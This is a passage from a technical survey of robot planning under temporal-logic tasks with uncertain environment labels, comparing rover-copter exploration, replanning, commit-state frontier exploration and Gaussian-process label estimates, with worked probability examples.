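Here B(x, q → q′) is the probability, under the current beliefs, that the labels at x move the automaton from q to q′. The planner treats the labels as independent and adds the probabilities of all label combinations that would cause this transition. The rover then follows the policy with the highest probability of completing the task.

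The vehicles take turns, with five steps for the copter and three for the rover. The copter heads for the cell with the highest

(uncertainty about the labels at x) + α · (probability that the rover will pass through x)

The uncertainty about a label is 1 when the belief is 0.5, and 0 when the belief is 0 or 1. In the experiment, the copter detects only obstacles and α is 1.5. A cell that the rover is certain to visit therefore scores at least 1.5 even if its label is already known, while a cell away from the route with a belief of 0.5 scores 1. As a result, the copter can keep returning to cells whose labels are already known.

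Hashimoto and colleagues prove that every belief converges to the truth, and that the rover's policy converges to the best policy for the true labels. The theorem requires that α is 0, that the copter chooses its target from the whole map, and that the sensors cover only the current cell and have errors that average out over many readings. It describes the result of unlimited exploration and does not limit what the rover might drive into while exploring. Hashimoto and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee that the rover avoids obstacles throughout the mission.

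The test used a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and four kinds of target. The rover could succeed by finding A, by finding B and then C, or by finding C and then D. From 100 random starting positions, the team completed 71 missions within 300 steps when the copter chose its target from the whole map, and 62 when it looked only one step ahead. That difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing from the whole map took 31 seconds of computing per exploration phase, while looking one step ahead took three.

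A mission counted as complete once the rover's calculated probability of success exceeded 0.98. This is a weak test because the product draws a cell's labels again at every step, much as the EstMDP redraws feature values. A plan to wait in a cell that probably does not contain the target can therefore have a calculated probability of success close to 1, and the mission may count as complete before the rover has checked the cell. The published algorithm also draws the automaton's next state at random from the beliefs, so the rover can record progress it has not made.

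The main advantage of this design is speed. An earlier design included the beliefs about all the cells in the planner's state. With 12 cells, it took 86 seconds to find a policy, compared with 0.13 seconds for the new design, and it ran out of memory on larger maps. The new design handled 100 cells in 20 seconds. However, the rover's planner does not account for what the rover will learn on the way, so only the copter actively seeks information.

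### Replanning when a label comes as a surprise

Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, have a single robot explore and carry out the task. Its moves are deterministic. For each cell x, the robot starts with a probability p(x, l) for every possible set l of labels, which lets it represent labels that cannot be true together. If action a leads from x to x′, the product's transition probability is

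P((x, q), a, (x′, q′)) = the sum of p(x′, l) over all sets l that move the automaton from q to q′

Every step has the same cost, discounted by a factor γ per step. Violating the formula costs as much as running forever without finishing the task, which is 100 if each step costs 1 and γ is 0.99. The robot computes the policy with the lowest expected cost and starts to follow it.

As it moves, the robot sees the true labels of its own cell and of every cell within a fixed number of moves (at least one). It sets its label probabilities for those cells to 0 or 1. If any label differs from what it believed, it computes a new policy.

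This method keeps the robot safe while it explores, under two assumptions. First, the robot observes neighbouring cells without error, so it always knows whether its next move would break the formula. Second, some policy always has a chance of completing the task. Such a policy has a lower expected cost than breaking the formula, so the best policy never includes a move that is certain to break it. Taheri and Aksaray also prove that the robot eventually completes the task, because it either finishes or keeps discovering labels until none are left.

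Neither assumption fits the reactor room well. The robot's radiation sensor works only where the robot stands, so it would discover a hot cell by entering it. Even if the robot knew the labels of adjacent cells, it could still enter a hot one if its wheels skidded. The second assumption also rules out one-way drops into areas from which the robot cannot finish its task.

The main experiment used 500 random 6-by-6 maps on which the robot had to pick something up and then deliver it. It completed the task on every map, in 9.75 steps on average. An older planner by Guo and Zavlanos, which never revises its plan, succeeded on only 139 maps, because it could wait forever in an empty cell for a label to appear. When Taheri and Aksaray added replanning, the older planner also succeeded on all 500 maps. Its average was higher, at 10.67 steps, but its median was slightly lower (8.5 steps against 9).

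The difference in computing time was much larger. With 400 cells, all with uncertain labels, the new method found a policy in 0.83 seconds, while the older method with replanning took 44.4 seconds. But the delivery task included nothing to avoid, so the benchmark did not test safety. Taheri and Aksaray tested avoidance only in demonstrations, including flights by a small drone that read the labels from printed markers.

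### Progress that rules out other ways to succeed

A robot can also reduce its chances of completing its task even if it has not violated the formula. Taheri and Aksaray (2026), in *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration*, consider a rescue robot that sees an injured person at the bottom of a slope it cannot climb. Going down counts as progress, but if there is no exit at the bottom, the robot can never finish.

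A commit state is an automaton state from which some sequence of labels would not complete the task, even though the same sequence would complete it from the start. Suppose a robot must either reach A before B, or reach B first and then C. Reaching A completes the task from the start, but not once the robot has passed B, because it then needs to find C, which may not exist. In the sample task, "has sample" is not a commit state, because any sequence that completes the task from the start also completes it from there.

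The robot starts with no information about where the labels are. It explores by moving to the edge of the known area, and it enters a commit state only if it has already found a way to finish the task from there or has nowhere else to explore. This rule resembles SafeMDP's requirement that the agent have a way back, but it applies to the task rather than the map.

The robot completed the rescue on all 500 maps, each of which had five one-way areas. An older exploration method, which avoided only moves that would break the formula, succeeded on 35% of them. But every map had at least one person and one exit outside the one-way areas, so the robot never had to risk entering one. The proof that the robot's method finds a solution whenever one exists relies on a similar assumption and on perfect sensing within the robot's range.

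Salanova and colleagues study a household robot that lacks perfect sensing. The robot recognises objects with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. It places the objects on a map, which it uses to estimate how far its task has progressed. It looks for missing objects near related ones, such as a fridge near a microwave, and carries out parts of the task as soon as it can.

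This robot came too close to the forbidden object in two of the 72 runs whose tasks included one, compared with six for the next-best strategy. Salanova and colleagues attribute such failures to objects the robot had not yet mapped. Their method has no safety theorem, and one like Taheri and Aksaray's would not apply to a robot that can overlook an object next to it.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) also uses the automaton to guide exploration, but its agent must learn the transitions. The agent observes only its current state's labels and sometimes explores at random, so it can break a "never" clause while learning.

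### Calculating labels from feature values

In both the rover-and-copter method and Taheri and Aksaray's, finding high radiation in one cell leaves the beliefs about neighboring cells unchanged. That is reasonable for a parcel, but for radiation it ignores what the reading suggests about nearby cells.

A yes-or-no label also discards information. If the limit is 1,000, readings of 450 and 990 are both labelled "not high", although 990 is a much stronger warning about the neighbouring cells. If an engineer later lowers the limit to 800, the old labels don't show which cells still pass.

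A GP for the feature avoids these problems. If a label is true when the feature at s lies between a and b, its probability is

P(a < f(s) ≤ b) = Φ((b − μ(s)) / σ(s)) − Φ((a − μ(s)) / σ(s))

where μ and σ are the GP's prediction and standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The EstMDP of Stephens et al. already uses this calculation for its intervals.

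In the earlier example with a lengthscale of two metres, 0 was the expected level and 1 the safety limit, and the robot measured −1. Suppose "low" means below 0, "medium" means between 0 and 1, and "high" means above 1. That single reading changes the probabilities of all three labels in an unvisited cell two metres away:

| Label | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.0% | 77.4% |
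| Medium | 34.1% | 20.3% |
| High | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Exactly one of these labels must be true. If a planner treated them as independent, as the rover's planner does, it would assign about 35% of the probability to impossible cases, such as a cell that is both low and high or has no label.

A formula can also combine several features. For example, G ¬(high ∧ steep) allows the robot to enter high radiation on level ground, where it can leave quickly, but not on a slope. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of high radiation and a 20% chance of being steep. The chance of both is 2% if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if the radioactive material always lies on steep ground. A GP with two outputs can learn such a correlation, whereas separate beliefs about "high" and "steep" cannot represent it.

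### Ten cells that are each 99% safe

The connections between cells matter most when a formula covers a whole path. Suppose a robot has to cross ten cells, each with a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all ten are safe depends on how their labels are related:

| Relation between the cells | Chance that the whole path is safe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 |
| Two independent groups of five, each all safe or all unsafe | 0.99² ≈ 0.980 |
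| All ten safe or all ten unsafe | 0.99 |

A robot that needs a 95% chance of crossing safely would reject the path in the first case and accept it in the other two. The chance is always at least 90%, because ten risks of 1% add up to at most 10%. Independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic assumption for a "never" clause, as long as the individual cell probabilities are right.

For an "eventually" clause, assuming independence can make the estimated probability of success too high or too low. Suppose the robot is looking for a sample and each of ten cells has a 10% chance of containing one. If the cells are independent, the chance of finding at least one sample is 65%. If either all ten cells or none contain a sample, the chance is 10%. If the robot knows that exactly one cell contains a sample, the chance is 100%. A formula with both kinds of clause can combine these errors,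 so a planner cannot correct for them just by being more cautious.

To include the connections, a planner could sample complete maps of the feature from the GP, as Budd and colleagues do for their tree search. It would work out the labels on each map, run the automaton along the planned path, and count the maps on which the path satisfies the formula. This is easy for a fixed path, but if the robot changes its route after each reading, the planner would have to search over many possible sequences of readings, which takes far more computing.

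### The combination that is still missing

No published method appears to combine unknown feature values, general LTL tasks and safety during exploration. Stephens et al. plan only for reach-avoid tasks, Taheri and Aksaray assume yes-or-no labels and perfect sensing, Jiang and colleagues give their robot all the labels at the start, and Zhang and Guo estimate each cell's labels separately.

Part of the combination would be straightforward, because each EstMDP state already includes an interval of feature values. If the interval boundaries match the thresholds in the formula, each state has known labels. Uncertainty about the labels then becomes uncertainty about which state the robot will enter next, so the ordinary product construction applies.

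The EstMDP's redrawn feature values would cause more trouble than before, though, because any "eventually" clause about the feature could seem achievable by revisiting the same cell. The test for a safe return would also have to change, because a route back may be safe to drive and still violate the task specification, for example by passing through a room that the formula forbids once the robot is carrying a sample.
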